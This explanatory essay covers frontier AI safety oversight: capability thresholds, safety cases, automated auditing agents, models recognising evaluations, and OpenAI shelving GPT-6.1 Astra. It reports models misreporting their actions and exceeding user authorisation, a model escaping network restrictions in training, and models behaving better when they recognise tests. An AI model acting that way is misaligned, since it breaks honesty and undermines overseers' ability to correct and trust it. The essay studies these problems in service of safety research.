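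OpenAI now bases its safeguard requirements on a model's capabilities (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so it needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, so it also needs sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

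OpenAI used a rule of this kind in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company required a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. On 7 August it concluded that a later model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It then extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

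Capability thresholds suit fine-tuning better than counting computation does, but someone has to test a model to learn that it has crossed one. The 2025 framework also tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that became more deceptive without improving at any of these would not cross any threshold.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule is more useful because OpenAI can produce several versions in six months. It also covers the forklift example, if OpenAI learns about the new connection.

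On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/16 has a perplexity of 16.

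Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that developers can calculate often and with little computation. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values are hard to compare partly because laboratories divide text differently. For example, if every word contains two tokens, a perplexity of 16 per word is equivalent to 4 per token. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

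The second weakness is more serious for rechecks, because a model that learns to reason for longer or to use a new tool may gain dangerous abilities while its perplexity hardly changes. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other evaluations, and those would have to detect such gains.

### Safety cases that expire

After rechecking a model, developers still have to show why the results justify using it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument they can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how test results could support such arguments about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues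 goals its developers did not intend.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm is the simplest to test, but also the most likely to stop being true. A company that relies on this argument can undermine it by making its models more capable, just as a manufacturer that calls a robot safe because its motors are weak would undermine that claim by fitting stronger ones.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

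The model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, and the reviewers' basic concern was that Google DeepMind was working to add many of them, such as situational awareness, which makes an AI product more useful. The reviewers recommend that developers state how long a safety case is valid, justify that period, and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. For example, a developer could say that the case lapses after three months, or earlier if a new version passes more than two of the stealth tests or someone gives the model a new tool.

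Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, the faulty changes went through privileged channels and got past the usual controls without anyone having to hide them.

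The tests gave moderate support for narrow claims, such as that Gemini did not reliably show great stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The safety case also didn't specify whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory.

Barrett and colleagues applied the standard for a deployment decision, but it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the document for one or had written it as research. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field, not only this company. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for the most capable models.

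OpenAI now wants developers to make such arguments before they continue training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that every reinforcement learning run for its most advanced models should require structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

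The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Both AI agents and people would check the training data. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which further progress would be blocked. The automatic graders that assign rewards would not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions.

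People would still decide whether a training run could go ahead. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Their responsibility for the safety case would count in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to refuse, although they may also be under pressure to finish the model. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also need to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model, because these uses could pass on its faults.

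By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. This makes sense because employees may give a model access to the internet and internal systems that it lacked during training. The company admits the new requirements slow its releases.

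### Automated auditors and researchers

Barrett and colleagues' review took about four person-months. A large company could easily do this for each major release, but it may also produce many intermediate versions. Suppose it tests ten versions a week in 20,000 conversations each, and one person can read 100 conversations a day. Reading them all would take 400 people working full time, so software will have to do most of the reading.

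AI agents can also carry out the investigation. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave agents a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent identified the flaw in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one in ten succeeded, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports. The researchers could do this because they had planted the flaw, but nobody knows the right answer in advance for a new model.

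Agents can now also try to repair the faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced several kinds of failure, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the most ambitious test, in which AI agents were given ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them and used the results to improve their next attempts. They had to raise the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

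Anthropic reports that the agents, which used its Claude model, made progress on all ten problems. It measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. A model that started out honest in 60% of tests would therefore reach 94% with the agents' method and 68% with the human researchers' method.

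The researchers also looked for signs that the agents had only learned to pass the benchmarks. The best methods worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a difficult user. The methods were also effective on models more than four times as large as the ones the agents had worked on. This is good evidence that agents can repair a known fault and that the repair carries over to somewhat different tests.

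However, people had chosen the ten problems and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues say they could study these failures because public benchmarks already existed. A fault like emergent misalignment had no benchmark until researchers noticed it. Even a 94% honesty score would mean 6 dishonest answers in 100, far more than most safety requirements for machines allow.

### When the model recognises the test

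A safety benchmark is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

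Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, and OpenAI found in September 2025 that training can make a model better at recognising tests. In one experimental run, the rate at which a model recognised tests in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers changed what the reasoning said about being in a test, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was being tested and more if it did not. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations run by Anthropic's automated auditor.

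These rates can make a worse model look better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.98 × 5% = 4.9%. Further training raises its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary tasks to 6%, but it now recognises 20.6% of tests. The measured rate is 0.794 × 6% ≈ 4.8%, so the update appears to have made the model slightly safer.

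Developers could correct for this if they knew exactly which tests the model had recognised, but it may recognise a test without writing that it has. A limit on recognition, like the one OpenAI proposes, has the same weakness. Developers could also unintentionally train a model to stop mentioning tests, and it would then meet the limit while still behaving differently when tested.

More realistic tests would help, especially ones built from real tasks, and so would methods that examine the network's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some tests. This suggests that the model's good results depended partly on recognising the tests. Barrett and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision with such serious possible consequences when nobody understands how the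 system works.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a recheck led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said on 28 September that the new model did not meet its safety and alignment standards.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz). It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it was more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

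Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A developer who judged the update only by how many tasks it completed might have released it.

The decision also shows why a list of dangerous capabilities isn't enough. Dishonest reports and unauthorised actions fall outside the three capability categories that the 2025 framework tracks. OpenAI found them in the recheck because it was also testing how the model behaved.

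The public accounts give no test scores, pass marks or number of trials. They do not explain how much of the testing was automated, whether the model recognised any of the tests, or how close the decision was. The *Journal* reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, but it is unclear whether they noticed the problems themselves or found them in the results of automated tests. The cause was also unknown at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would investigate it and continue to use the same base model for later versions.

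Those versions will need some fresh tests, because OpenAI may have trained them until they passed the ones that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### Who should decide?

The case for automated evaluation is mainly about speed, because if only people can check models, either the checks or the models will be delayed. AiNews reports that OpenAI expanded its automated tests because updates had become more frequent and less dependent on major training runs. Experts would still investigate some questions in depth. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits progress in alignment, and report that their agents outperformed people on one open research problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how safety research can keep up when AI models are already helping to build their successors.

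The opposing view is that the results, however quick, aren't good enough to act on. The agents that repaired ten known faults had benchmarks to work towards, and the auditing agents missed a planted flaw more often than they found it. An AI evaluator may also share the blind spots of the model it examines, especially if one was built from the other. Developers can slow down instead, as OpenAI did after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

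The two views are compatible if automated test results count more towards stopping a release than approving one. A model that recognises a safety test will usually try to pass it, so recognition casts much more doubt on a pass than on a failure. GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were therefore a good reason to hold it back, even if the tests were imperfect. If it had passed, OpenAI would still have needed to know how often the model had recognised the tests and what the tests hadn't covered.

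Answering those questions requires people who did not build the model or its tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards and whether monitors would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests, which comes closest to checking whether passing them is evidence that a model is aligned.

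Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz points out that they will not be able to read the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
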